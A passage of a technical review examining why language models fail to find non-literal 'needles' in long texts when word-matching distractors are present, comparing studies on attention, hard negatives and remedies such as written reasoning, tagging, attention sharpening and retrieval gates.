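Chroma varied the topic of the haystack separately. It placed needles about writing and needles about search technology in both Paul Graham's essays and research papers. In the essays, the needles about writing, which fit the surrounding text, were harder to find than those about search. In the papers, the choice of needle made little difference, even though the two kinds differed more in their similarity to the haystack. A shared topic may therefore make a needle harder to find in some texts, but two haystacks are too few to establish when it does.

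### Overall similarity to the question

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven models on a much wider range of tasks, using 11 datasets that covered document questions, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Each question appeared alone, with random documents, with an unrelated chat history, or with "hard negatives", passages that seem relevant but don't help. Hard negatives caused the largest average drop in performance in all seven models, ranging from 30% to 81%, compared with 8% to 64% for random documents.

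The most dramatic figure, an 80.6% drop for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, is based on a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down. This model's score on one tool-use task fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of the same 11 scores fell by 45%, which is still large.

The harm also depended on the task, but differently for each model. On the multi-paragraph questions of MuSiQue, hard negatives cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 87.3 to 37.4, while random documents cut it only to 85.0. On competition mathematics, hard negatives harmed the same model slightly less than random documents did. DeepSeek-R1 showed almost the reverse pattern. Hard negatives cut its mathematics score from 76.0 to 41.4, but on MuSiQue they were barely worse than random documents.

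Lee and colleagues then sorted the pairs of question and distractor into five bins by similarity. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer chains of reasoning. This trend may only reflect the type of distractor, because the bins mix random documents, chat histories and hard negatives, and the most similar bins probably hold mostly hard negatives. The similarity score also can't separate shared words from shared meaning, because it comes from an embedding model and both raise it.

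Their attention analysis has similar limits. They added an irrelevant sentence to simple arithmetic problems and found that Qwen3-4B-Thinking attended more to that sentence in the problems it got wrong. The extra attention may have caused the errors, or the model may have gone back over the whole prompt, including the irrelevant sentence, because it was having difficulty with the problem. The experiment also didn't vary word overlap and topic separately, and the texts were short.

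### What each test varies

The table compares these distractors with the hard passages that Gao and colleagues selected using a word-based search program, and with Modarressi and colleagues' newspaper sentence.

| Study and distractor | What it shares with the question | Does the needle share it too? | Does it offer an answer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, reused name | A name | No separate needle | No | 1 to 8 points lower than with new names |
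| Liu, same format | Most words, but not the key noun | Yes | For another noun | Loss of 0.02 to 0.34 nats |
| Liu, rival value | Most words, including the key noun | Yes | A rival one | Loss of 1.38 to 3.24 nats |
| Ghaffari and colleagues, same world | Topic | Yes | No | No errors |
| Ghaffari and colleagues, same pattern | "Castle" | Yes | For another character | Claude down 11.1 points, GPT-4.1 down 3.3 |
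| Ghaffari and colleagues, same surname | "Castle" and the surname | Yes | For another character | Claude unchanged, GPT-4.1 down 1.7 points |
| Chroma, near miss | Most words | Mostly | A near miss | Lower accuracy, more so in long texts |
| Lee and colleagues, hard negatives | Topic and often words | Varies | Varies | Average scores down 30% to 81% |
| Gao and colleagues, hard passages | Several words, usually the topic | Usually | Not the right one | Llama 3.1 8B down from 87.0% to 62.0% on one dataset |
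| Modarressi and colleagues, newspaper sentence | The key word | No | No | GPT-4o's effective length down from 8,000 tokens to 1,000 |

Of the retrieval tests in this table, only the newspaper test deliberately adds a sentence that contains the question's key word when the needle lacks it, and that offers no answer of its own. If repeating a distinctive word raises a passage's attention score by some amount, the newspaper test would raise only the distractor's score, shrinking the needle's margin over it by that amount. In Liu's test, the margin would stay the same because the needle and the rival both contain "river".

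That would explain how repeated words could do little harm in the tests of Liu and of Ghaffari and colleagues but a great deal in NoLiMa. This is still an inference, because none of these studies measured the margin in both situations. A direct comparison would put four sentences into the same NoLiMa haystack, one at a time and in the same place: the newspaper article about Dresden, the reopening of the Frauenkirche, Marta beside the Kiasma museum and Omar beside the opera house. For the haystack with Omar, either name would have to count as correct.

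## Whether word matching is a shortcut that crowds out inference

The newspaper sentence may simply outscore the opera house in a contest for attention weight. Or finding "Dresden" in the text may stop the model from looking for anything associated with Dresden. Calling word matching a shortcut suggests the second possibility, and there is also a third, in which the model finds the needle and goes wrong afterwards:

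- The shortcut explanation: the model looks for repeated words and uses associations only when it finds none.
- The weak-signal explanation: the model always looks for associations as well, but an associated passage gets a low attention score, so any strong competitor takes most of the weight.
- The interference explanation: heads attend to the needle as before, but content from the distractor disturbs the answer.

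| Explanation | Accuracy in a long text without a distractor | Needle's attention once a distractor is added | Answer if attention is forced back onto the needle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | No reason to fall | Falls, because the search for associations stops | Recovers |
| Weak signal | Falls with length | Falls, because the distractor takes weight | Recovers |
| Interference | No reason to fall | Stays the same | Stays wrong |

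NoLiMa's accuracy scores bear directly on the first of these predictions and only indirectly on the others.

### Sentences written to fool reading systems

The shortcut idea is older than large language models. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, suspected that the best systems of the time answered questions by matching keywords. On SQuAD, where each question comes with a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, these systems were close to human scores. Jia and Liang added one sentence to the end of each paragraph that resembled the question but didn't answer it. They produced the sentences in four steps:

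1. Change the question's meaning by replacing some words with antonyms or with similar names and numbers. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Pick a fake answer of the same type as the real one, such as "Central Park".
3. Turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
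4. Have crowdworkers correct the grammar and remove any sentence that contradicts the real answer.

Each system was tested on up to five versions of each added sentence, and only the most harmful version counted. The average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75.4 to 36.4 across 16 published systems. With one version picked at random, the average was about 46, while human readers' score dropped only 3.4 points, to 89.2. When the added sentence caused one of the four systems studied most closely to answer wrongly, the system took its answer from that sentence 96.6% of the time.

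These sentences contain a fake answer and copy the question's structure, so they test much more than word matching. Another of Jia and Liang's attacks comes closer to testing word matching alone. It added ten words of gibberish, which a search picked from common words and the question's own words, and the average score of the four systems fell from 75.7 to 6.7. When the search used only common words, the average fell to 46.1. Including the question's words therefore more than doubled the drop, but the search also exploited the quirks of each system. Gibberish tuned to one system left the others with scores between 25 and 61.

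Distractors were somewhat less harmful when the question shared wording with the right passage. For one system, 41.5% of the questions it still answered correctly shared four consecutive words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. Both the shortcut and the weak-signal explanations predict this, since a literal match helps the right passage under either.

Retraining gave the clearest sign of a shortcut. Jia and Liang trained one system on paragraphs with added sentences, and its score on such paragraphs rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the score fell to 39.2. The system had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers, without getting much better at identifying which sentence answered the question.

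An attack's success also depends on which words the system relies on. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) estimates how much each question word contributed to a system's prediction in 100 of these attacks. An attack could succeed by changing a meaningful word that the system gave little or no importance, but it failed when the added sentence lacked a meaningful word that the system relied on heavily. Similarly, in the secret-code test, sentences that shared almost everything with the question except "river" did little harm.

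The 2017 systems were small networks trained for this one task, so their failures don't establish how a large language model searches a book. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual long-context benchmark, reports a similar tendency in newer models, which put too much weight on repeated names and overlapping wording when neighboring sentences discuss similar things. But this finding is also based only on the models' answers, and a model that compared both words and meaning but gave more weight to words could behave the same way.

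### What NoLiMa's scores rule out

The newspaper test contradicts a strict version of the shortcut explanation, in which a model uses associations only when no words match. The distractor put a matching word in every text, so such a model should have failed at every length, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B both kept high base scores. The shortcut explanation also doesn't account for the fall in accuracy in ordinary NoLiMa texts, where the filter has removed the matching words.

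Modarressi and colleagues ran further tests on Llama 3.3 70B that separate drawing an inference from finding the needle. In one, they kept the haystack and the question's wording the same but listed four names as possible answers: the right one and those of three characters from the haystack. The "direct" questions are the earlier ones that contain the needle's keyword.

| Question | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
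|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 98.3 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| One hop | 84.1 | 73.2 | 56.2 |
| One hop, four names listed | 98.7 | 97.4 | 93.1 |
| Two hops | 57.4 | 42.7 | 25.9 |
| Two hops, four names listed | 96.3 | 94.6 | 87.2 |

Guessing can't account for the improvement. If the model answered 25.9% of the two-hop questions correctly at 32,000 tokens and guessed among four names on the rest, it would score about 44%. It scored 87.2%, which suggests that it can usually connect the opera house with Saxony in a text of that length once the names narrow its search.

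The list of names helps by adding a literal match, because "Yuki" now appears in both the question and the needle. But the other three names also match passages in the haystack, so word matches alone would do little to distinguish Yuki. The model apparently has to combine the matches with something else to choose correctly, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that word matching is a shortcut that prevents inference.

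However, a model that picks Yuki may not always be relying on an association with Saxony. The haystack filter keeps the needle's character out of the surrounding books, so Yuki appears only in one sentence that doesn't belong to the story. The model could pick Yuki because the name stands out. If it always did so, scores on one-hop and two-hop questions should be about the same, so the six-point gap at 32,000 tokens suggests that the association plays some part. Asking which of the same four characters has been to Lisbon would show how often the model picks Yuki without any reason in the text.

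### How the second hop and the length of the text add up

The weak-signal explanation predicts that a less direct association should be easier to lose. The ordinary scores for Llama 3.3 70B agree:

| | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hop | 97.1 | 93.6 | 90.3 | 84.1 | 73.2 | 56.2 |
| Two hops | 90.6 | 79.8 | 70.7 | 57.4 | 42.7 | 25.9 |
| Gap in points | 6.5 | 13.8 | 19.6 | 26.7 | 30.5 | 30.3 |
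| One-hop odds divided by two-hop odds | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

Modarressi and colleagues emphasize that the gap widens with length. Part of the widening comes from using percentages, which leave little room for a gap when both scores are near 100. The last row, calculated from their scores, instead uses odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. By that measure, the gap between Llama's one-hop and two-hop scores is about the same at every length.

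Softmax would produce this pattern if a second hop lowered the needle's attention score by a fixed amount. The second hop would reduce the ratio of the needle's weight to the weight of everything else by a fixed factor, and the ratio would halve each time the filler doubled, with one hop or two. As the context grew 32-fold, from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, Llama's odds of a right answer fell by a factor of 26 for one hop and 28 for two.

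The agreement may be partly luck, because accuracy isn't attention mass and each score averages many different needles. GPT-4o also doesn't follow the same rule. Its odds fell by a factor of 11 for one hop and 56 for two, and the second hop didn't hurt its performance up to 4,000 tokens. The scores are consistent with a weak signal in Llama but don't establish one in models generally.

Another test separates the effect of context length from that of the needle's position. Modarressi and colleagues placed the needle only within the last 2,000 tokens, at the same distances from the end for every context length. Llama encodes the relative distance between tokens, and adding text before the needle doesn't change its distance from the question, so any drop in performance as the context grows must have another cause.

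On one-hop questions, accuracy still depended on where the needle was in those 2,000 tokens. On two-hop questions, accuracy was fairly even across positions but dropped as the whole text grew. In the full-length test with two-hop questions, longer texts also lowered accuracy when the needle was at the very beginning or end, where models usually retrieve best.

Modarressi and colleagues conclude that attention becomes less effective as the number of tokens grows. That fits the weak-signal explanation, but the added text can also change how the model represents the needle. The vectors for "Semper Opera House" draw on all the text before them, so 30,000 tokens of unrelated fiction could weaken their link to Dresden before the model reaches the question. Comparing the landmark's attention keys in short and long texts would separate the two effects.

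These results don't rule out a milder shortcut, in which a matching word weakens the search for associations without stopping it. It is hard to tell from accuracy whether this happens or a stronger signal outweighs a weaker one, because in both cases the newspaper sentence would lower accuracy most for hard associations in long texts.

### Can the distractor do harm after the needle has been read?

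A model can find the right passage and still give the wrong answer. GPT-4.1 cited the correct record in both of the same-pattern errors described earlier. Du and colleagues found that as texts grew longer, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on most tasks fell much further than their ability to reproduce the evidence word for word. *MWE-ECL* (2026) tests a decision that depends on a distant scenario, and uses a control question to check whether the model can still retrieve that scenario. A model can retrieve it and still make the decision that fits the usual meaning of nearby words.

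Those experiments concern length or conflicting meanings. Other researchers have studied how irrelevant text could disturb an answer inside a model. They used prompts of a few words so that they could trace the effect of individual attention heads.

#### Words that become more likely because they appeared earlier

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, studied "contextual entrainment", a model's tendency to give a higher logit to any token that has already appeared in the prompt. They put a short context, such as "Bananas are yellow", before a factual question, such as one about Greece. They tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with related facts, unrelated facts, false statements and single random words. Every type of context raised the probability of the words it contained, often by a factor of 10 to 100, though usually from a very low starting point. False statements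 had a stronger effect than true ones.

The team then searched for the heads responsible in Llama 3.1 8B by learning which ones to switch off. For questions about capital cities, it found 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total. When the prompt mentioned a distracting city, that city's average rank among the possible next tokens was 37.5. Switching off the 36 heads lowered it to 1,289.6, close to its rank when the prompt didn't mention the city. This had little effect on the model's other abilities.

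The correct capital had an average rank of 1.00 in all these conditions. Even with the distractor present and all heads working, its logit was on average 7.7 higher than the distracting city's, which makes it roughly 2,000 times as likely. The experiment shows which heads promote a repeated word, but their effect was rarely strong enough to change the answer in this test.

Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested a related effect across 19 types of fact, using same-format distractors in prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". In Llama 3.1 8B, the correct answer's lead in logits fell by 3.86 on average, but that average includes only the 1,722 of 2,280 prompts in which the model originally favored the correct answer and the distractor cut that answer's lead by at least 0.5.

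Niu and colleagues had found different heads for different types of fact. Zheng and Shi found a shared set of 80 heads whose removal more than restored the lost lead, and 75 of them also appeared in at least one search on a single type of fact. The effect may therefore depend partly on the same heads across types of fact, although the set was chosen for its ability to restore the lead.

Entrainment is a poor explanation for the newspaper test. It would make "article" or "newspaper" more likely, but neither answers a question that asks for a character. "Dresden" is already in the question and "Yuki" is already in the needle, so both should get a similar boost without the distractor, as should the thousands of other words in the haystack.

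#### A right answer that loses support

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Intrusion Pathway* why irrelevant text also lowers the logit of the right answer. In their running example, the model completes "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful." before this prompt lowers the logit for "Berlin" by 1.1, although the added sentence names no other capital and is on an unrelated topic.

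The main prompts used sentences of about 12 tokens and Wikipedia paragraphs of about 100. The researchers removed paragraphs that overlapped with the question in words or meaning. They tested five open models on facts learned in training and on identifying who received an object in a one-sentence story.

They identified "intrusion heads", which attend to the irrelevant text and give the right answer less support when it is present. They then split the output of head $h$ into two parts:

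$$o_h = P_h + U_h$$

$P_h$ comes from the irrelevant text and $U_h$ from everything else, including the question. $P_h$ promoted words related to the distractor but had almost no direct effect on the right answer. Most of the right answer's loss came from a smaller $U_h$, meaning the heads were taking less useful information from the question.

This looks like interference, but competition for attention can also shrink $U_h$. The intrusion heads moved some of their attention from the question to the irrelevant text. If a head gives that text a share $a_h$ of its weight, and nothing else changes, its contribution from everything else shrinks by a factor of $1-a_h$. Blocking the irrelevant text shares out that weight again. With the head's inputs held fixed, its output becomes

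$$\frac{U_h}{1-a_h}$$

If $a_h$ were 0.3, the remaining contributions would be 1.43 times as large. When Kukreja and colleagues separated the two effects of blocking, removing $P_h$ did the most to reduce support for the distractor, while the larger $U_h$ increased direct support for the right answer by restoring lost attention weight.

Other results suggest that lost attention weight at the final position isn't the whole explanation. For a wider group of heads in the middle layers, blocking attention from the end of the prompt to the irrelevant text raised the right answer's logit by at most 0.17. Replacing those heads' outputs with those from a prompt without the irrelevant text recovered 41% to 90% of the loss. The damage must partly reach these heads by another route, perhaps through question tokens that had already attended to the irrelevant text. But attention could also have been lost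 at those earlier tokens, so this does not prove that the irrelevant text interferes after the model has attended to it.

Kukreja and colleagues also tested longer tasks, where blocking about ten intrusion heads from reading the context recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors, averaged over two arithmetic tests, HotpotQA and a medical question-answering test. Recovery was lowest, at 48.5%, on HotpotQA, which is the closest of these tasks to NoLiMa because the model must find two supporting passages among other Wikipedia paragraphs.

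Replacing the entire vector at the last position with one from a prompt without distractors recovered 97.6%. This result does little to distinguish lost attention from later interference. The vector carries whatever the model has gathered for its next word, so a clean copy should restore the answer in either case.

#### Why short prompts may not resemble a long search

In most of these experiments, the model only has to recall a fact it learned in training, so the text contains no needle for a distractor to draw attention from. In NoLiMa, the model can recall where the opera house is, but the information about Yuki appears only in the text, so failing to find that sentence is enough to cause an error.

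The irrelevant prefixes are also added to a prompt with almost no other text, whereas a NoLiMa haystack is already full of unrelated fiction. If unrelated prose disturbs the answer in general, most of that disturbance should be present before the newspaper sentence is added. The sentence adds the repeated word, and the main intrusion prompts are designed to exclude such words.

Zheng and Shi leave open whether their findings apply to long-context retrieval. Interference is still possible in the newspaper test, but none of these studies directly supports it as the main cause.

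### An experiment that could decide

A useful experiment would keep the question about Dresden fixed and change only the needle and the distractor. One needle would say that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the other that she lives next to the Dresden Opera House. Each needle would appear in three versions of the same haystack, one with nothing added, one with the newspaper article about Dresden, and one with an article about Lisbon as a control.

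Accuracy alone would provide some evidence. If the newspaper sentence interferes after the model has read the needle, it should lower accuracy by a similar amount for both needles. If the shortcut or weak-signal explanation is right, accuracy should fall much more for the Semper needle, because the other needle has its own literal match with the question.

To distinguish pure competition from the milder shortcut explanation, a researcher would compare the attention on the needle with the attention on ordinary filler. Under pure competition, the distractor takes weight from both in proportion. For example, a head might give the needle 0.40 and filler 0.60 before the newspaper sentence is added and takes 0.50. If the needle falls to 0.20 and filler to 0.30, their ratio hasn't changed, so the distractor has only competed for weight. If the needle falls to 0.05 and filler only to 0.45, the distractor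 has also weakened the match between the question and the opera house, which would support the milder shortcut explanation.

The comparison has to start in the earliest layers where the needle begins to stand out. After a question token attends to the newspaper sentence, later layers compute their queries from the token's changed vector, so a loss of attention weight early on could look like a weaker match later. The researcher should also measure attention while the model processes "Dresden" in the question, because the model may finish its search before it starts to answer.

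The last step is to change the model's attention and see whether its answer changes. Blocking attention to the newspaper sentence would show whether the harm depends on reading it. A more informative test would leave the sentence visible and return the needle's attention weight to its earlier level. If the model then answered correctly, that would point to lost attention as the cause, while continued failure would point to interference. The heads that Gema and colleagues selected with Logit-Contribution Scoring would be good targets because they matter on NoLiMa. A smaller open model such as Llama 3.1 8B would need less compute, but its base score is only 76.7, so the texts would have to be short and the test should include only questions the model answers correctly without a distractor.

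Much of the method already exists. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) describes ways to keep only the attention on the needle, remove that attention, or spread it evenly over the needle's tokens. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), a study of how models count items in a long text, measures attention, replaces the internal activity at needles, and switches off attention heads.

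Several retrieval studies contain part of the design:

- Ghaffari and colleagues measured the attention on every distractor across 272 heads of Gemma-3-4B, but their question asked directly for a secret code, so the needle didn't require an association.
- Liu linked lost attention to errors, but with needles that share the question's words and without changing the attention.
- Chroma varied both distractors and the similarity between question and needle. According to PromptHub's *why long context windows still dont work*, a software company's blog post, the distractor test used needles that closely resembled the question, so it didn't cross the two factors.

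A limited search found no study that tests both kinds of needle with and without a word-match distractor, measures attention to the needle and the distractor, and then changes that attention.

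## What has been tried against it

Researchers have tried to improve long-context retrieval before settling why it fails. For the Dresden question, a remedy could put the landmark's name into the search, raise the needle's attention score, lower the newspaper sentence's score, or remove competing passages. Two teams used NoLiMa to test written reasoning and the addition of labels, but left out the newspaper sentence. Tests of the other remedies mostly used questions that share words with the right passage.

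### Writing out the association

A model that reasons in writing before it answers adds words to its own context. When asked who has been to Dresden, it might write that the city's landmarks include the Zwinger, the Frauenkirche and the Semper Opera House. "Semper Opera House" then appears both in the needle, which is the sentence about Yuki, and in the model's own text, so an attention head can find the needle by a literal match. If this always worked, ordinary questions would become about as easy as those that name the needle's keyword.

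Modarressi and colleagues tried step-by-step prompting on Llama 3.3 70B. They warned the model that the answer might require an inference, and asked for an explanation of at most three sentences followed by the name on a new line.

| | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hop, answer only | 90.3 | 84.1 | 73.2 | 56.2 |
| One hop, with reasoning | 95.6 | 91.1 | 82.6 | 60.6 |
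| Two hops, answer only | 70.7 | 57.4 | 42.7 | 25.9 |
| Two hops, with reasoning | 82.4 | 70.1 | 56.7 | 34.3 |

Reasoning helped at every length, but less in longer texts. At 4,000 tokens, it multiplied the odds of a right answer by 2.3 for one-hop questions and 1.9 for two-hop questions. At 32,000 tokens, the factors were 1.2 and 1.5.

At 4,000 tokens, two-hop questions with reasoning scored 8 points lower than one-hop questions without reasoning, and at 32,000 tokens they scored 22 points lower. This suggests that the written step did not reliably turn "Saxony" into "Dresden".

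Modarressi and colleagues attribute the limited gain to the form of the questions, which contain a single clue and can't be split into simpler questions. A model could still list candidates, but three sentences leave little room to list a whole state's landmarks. The prompt also didn't ask for a list, and the scores don't show whether the model wrote one.

The team also tested three models trained to reason at greater length, using the 10 hardest of the 58 question-needle pairs:

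| Model | Base score | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 99.9 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 60.1 | 31.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 99.9 | 91.4 | 75.5 | 49.4 | 20.7 |
| o3-mini | 98.8 | 52.8 | 36.9 | 25.5 | 18.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, with reasoning prompt | 97.1 | 73.0 | 51.2 | 31.8 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, answer only | 98.3 | 55.5 | 37.2 | 16.7 | 8.9 |

The closest comparison is between Llama 3.3 70B and the DeepSeek model, which DeepSeek built by training Llama 3.3 70B on reasoning written by its larger R1 model. The DeepSeek model scored far higher than Llama at 4,000 tokens, but its lead shrank to 12 points at 32,000. Some of that lead may come from the team's choice to use the pairs that were hardest in the main experiment, which included Llama 3.3 70B but none of the reasoning models.

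A cap of 1,536 tokens on reasoning and answer together may have lowered the reasoning models' scores. These results also date from early 2025, and GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, later found almost all the diet needles in texts of more than 200,000 tokens. Those needles may suit written reasoning especially well, because few diets rule out fish and a model can quickly write "vegan" as it reasons.

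With the newspaper sentence in the text, reasoning could help a model rule out the article, which names no character, and search again. It could also hurt, because each time the model writes "Dresden", it adds another position from which an attention head can match the article.

### Labelling the passages

Another approach adds tags to the text. In Tagging-Augmented Generation, Pal and colleagues split the text into chunks, have a language model or an entity-recognition program label them by category, and wrap each labelled passage in tags such as "Buildings & Landmarks". In the prompt, they define the categories and suggest looking in the tagged passages. The labels don't depend on the question, so a user can store and reuse them.

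These are the NoLiMa scores for two Claude models, the second with thinking on:

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 16,000 | 32,000 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tags | 46.0 | 32.7 | 55.8 | 45.6 |
| Category definitions in the prompt only | 50.3 | 36.5 | 59.2 | 49.9 |
| Definitions and spaCy's general tags | 47.7 | 34.6 | 60.4 | 47.9 |
| Definitions and "privileged" tags | 48.4 | 38.5 | 60.8 | 52.4 |

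Pal and colleagues report a relative gain of up to 17% at 32,000 tokens. The best absolute gains were about 6 and 7 points, and nearly two-thirds of each came from the definitions alone, with no change to the text.

The best scores at that length also depended on knowledge of the benchmark, because the "privileged" categories came from NoLiMa's own keyword types. Using spaCy, a standard language-processing library with no information about the benchmark, added only about 2 points over the baseline and did worse than using the definitions alone.

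A landmark tag marks the passages that mention landmarks but doesn't create a literal match with "Dresden", so the model still has to connect the right passage with the city. The privileged categories also appear to include cities, so the tagger would probably mark the newspaper sentence too.

### Sharpening all the attention

Softmax has a temperature, usually written $\tau$, that divides every attention score before the exponential. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between scores. Gao and colleagues expected this to help when the needle has the highest score. With $\tau = 0.9$, a margin of 2.5 between the needle and a hard distractor grows to 2.8, and the needle's weight per token rises from 12 to 16 times the distractor's.

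Lowering the temperature to sharpen attention made Llama 3.1 8B less accurate on Natural Questions at every share of hard passages tested. Gao and colleagues suggest that because the model was trained with a temperature of 1, changing it disrupts how the model uses attention, even where the new attention weights look better. If the change applied to every head, as their formula implies, it also altered heads that normally combine information from many tokens. They didn't test this explanation, but sharpening only the retrieval heads would be one way to do so.

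Results elsewhere are mixed. *DySCO* uses the same kind of sharpening as a baseline, tuning the temperature for each range of context lengths. At 128,000 tokens, this baseline raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on HotpotQA from 46 to 51 but lowered its score on a multiple-choice task from 61 to 56.

If "Dresden" scores 2 higher than a needle token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.9 increases the lead to 2.2 and raises its weight from 7.4 to 9.2 times that of the needle token. Ghaffari and colleagues also warn that a lower temperature can strengthen a distractor. In their theorem, the lead a distractor needs is proportional to the temperature, so for a threshold of 0.35, the same change reduces it from 0.62 to 0.56.

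### Raising the scores of selected tokens

The method in *DySCO* raises only some scores, and it chooses them again for each token the model writes:

1. Run the model through its middle layers and average the attention weights of a few query-focused retrieval heads (16 in the ablations). Blend the result with the averages from earlier steps.
2. Rank the tokens by this average and keep the smallest set that holds 95% or 97.5% of the total weight, up to 8,192 tokens.
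3. Add $\log\beta$ to the attention scores of those tokens in every head, where $\beta$ is greater than 1, and run the whole model to produce the next token.

Adding $\log\beta$ to a score multiplies the token's weight by $\beta$ before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. The method needs no training. Most of the computing goes into reading the input, so the extra pass adds only about 4% to 6% to the total when a model writes 8,000 tokens from a 128,000-token text.

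At 128,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B gained 6.7 points on LongBench v2, a set of realistic long-document questions, and 3.5 points on CLIPPER, which tests claims about whole books. It also gained 3.5 points on MRCR, which asks for one conversation out of many similar ones. Of the three, MRCR most resembles a test with distractors, but the researchers had used it to choose their settings, so its gain is weaker evidence.

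An ablation on the same model shows how much depends on the choice of heads and on updating the selected tokens:

| | LongBench v2, 64,000 tokens | Path tracing, 16,000 tokens | Multiple choice, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model | 43.4 | 19 | 61 |
| Random heads choose the tokens | 47.0 | 20 | 63 |
| Retrieval heads choose once | 47.5 | 23 | 64 |
| Retrieval heads choose at every step | 51.2 | 33 | 66 |

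Random heads produced almost half the gain on LongBench v2 but hardly any on path tracing, where the model follows links through a long list and must look up a new one at each step.

None of the main experiments uses NoLiMa or adds a word-match distractor. The method would help with the newspaper sentence only if the retrieval heads selected the opera house and left out "Dresden". If they selected both, both scores would rise by $\log\beta$ and the ratio of their attention weights would stay the same. In the earlier worked example, with 32,000 filler tokens and a distractor that scores 2 higher, the needle's attention mass is 0.11. If the heads selected both, even a very large $\beta$ would raise that only to 0.12, because it would remove the filler's share but the distractor would still score 2 higher.

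### Training the model to use the right passage

Training could change how the model scores passages. *From Interpretability to Performance* introduces RetMask, in which the normal model and a copy with its retrieval heads disabled answer the same user prompts. Direct preference optimization then trains the model to make the normal answers more likely and the copy's answers less likely. The prompts average only 64 tokens, so the training involves no long documents.

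RetMask raised Llama 3.1 8B's average at 128,000 tokens on HELMET, a collection of long-context tasks, from 46.40 to 48.68. The model's score for answers with citations rose from 3.09 to 5.25, and its score for ranking passages rose from 13.73 to 18.16. Part of the gain in the average comes from preference training itself, since the average still rose to 47.19 when the damaged copy had other heads disabled instead. On Qwen3-8B, RetMask raised the average from 44.73 to 45.62, while disabling heads at random raised it to 45.86.

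RetMask selects heads by the copy criterion, which was little better than chance at finding the heads that matter on NoLiMa. RetMask's gains are therefore little reason to expect better retrieval when the needle shares no words with the question. A version that disabled the heads found by Logit-Contribution Scoring might be more relevant to that case.

An earlier method trains a model to treat a full document like a version with the distractions removed. In *Reducing Distraction in Long-Context Language Models by Focused Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on each document twice, once in full and once with only the passages relevant to the question. The training made the model's final vectors more similar for the two versions of a document and less similar for different documents.

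The results depended on how the relevant passages were chosen. On Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, ordinary fine-tuning gave an F1 score of 48.7. The new method gave 51.3 when a search program chose passages by their similarity to the question, and 59.6 when it used the evidence marked in the dataset. For the Dresden question, a search program that chose the newspaper sentence over the right passage would teach the model to focus on the distractor. Marked evidence would avoid that problem, but it requires someone to mark the passages.

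### Shortening the text

Removing passages reduces the competition for attention, but it also shortens the text. Gao and colleagues tried to separate the two effects with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. One series started with 80% hard distractors and removed only those. The other started with 20% hard distractors and removed only random passages. The published percentages give these approximate amounts of hard text, in tokens:

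| Total length | Hard text left when removing hard passages | Hard text left when removing random passages |
|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 105,000 | 26,000 |
| 110,000 | 84,000 | 26,000 |
| 89,000 | 63,000 | 26,000 |
| 69,000 | 43,000 | 26,000 |
| 47,000 | 21,000 | 26,000 |
| 27,000 | 1,000 | 26,000 |

Accuracy rose by about the same amount in both series until the text was down to 47,000 tokens, although the first series lost four-fifths of its hard text over that range and the second lost none. The recovery in the second series therefore can't come from having fewer hard distractors. Accuracy rose more in the first series only in the last step, when almost all the remaining hard passages were removed.

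In another test, Gao and colleagues shortened the text while keeping the share of hard distractors fixed at 20%, 50% or 80%. Accuracy rose along nearly the same curve in all three cases, and they attribute the rise to the shorter length. But shortening the text at a fixed ratio also removes hard distractors. At 50%, cutting the text from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens reduces the hard distractors from about 65,000 tokens to 13,000. By the softmax formula, that reduction alone should raise accuracy, so no single curve can show whether accuracy rose because the text was shorter or because fewer hard distractors competed for attention.

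Comparing the curves suggests that length does some harm that competition on Llama's retrieval heads doesn't explain. A text of 131,000 tokens with a 20% hard share contains about 26,000 hard tokens, and one of 27,000 tokens with an 80% share contains about 22,000. The hard competition is almost the same, yet the shorter text must score higher, because the curves nearly overlap and rise as the text shrinks. The longer text also has some 100,000 more tokens of easy filler, but by the average gap measured on those heads, these weigh only as much as about 300 hard tokens.

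This is only a related case, because hard passages don't distract through matching words alone. The newspaper test has one distractor to remove, and if a filter misses it, the matching words stay in the context.

### Why a word-based selector would drop the needle

Ghaffari and colleagues propose a retrieve-then-read gate, in which a search program picks the $K$ most promising chunks and the model answers from those alone. They tested a version with BM25 and GPT-4.1 on texts of 4,000 to 512,000 tokens. They report that a gate can improve how the model uses evidence, but that the net benefit depends on whether the selected chunks include the passage with the answer.

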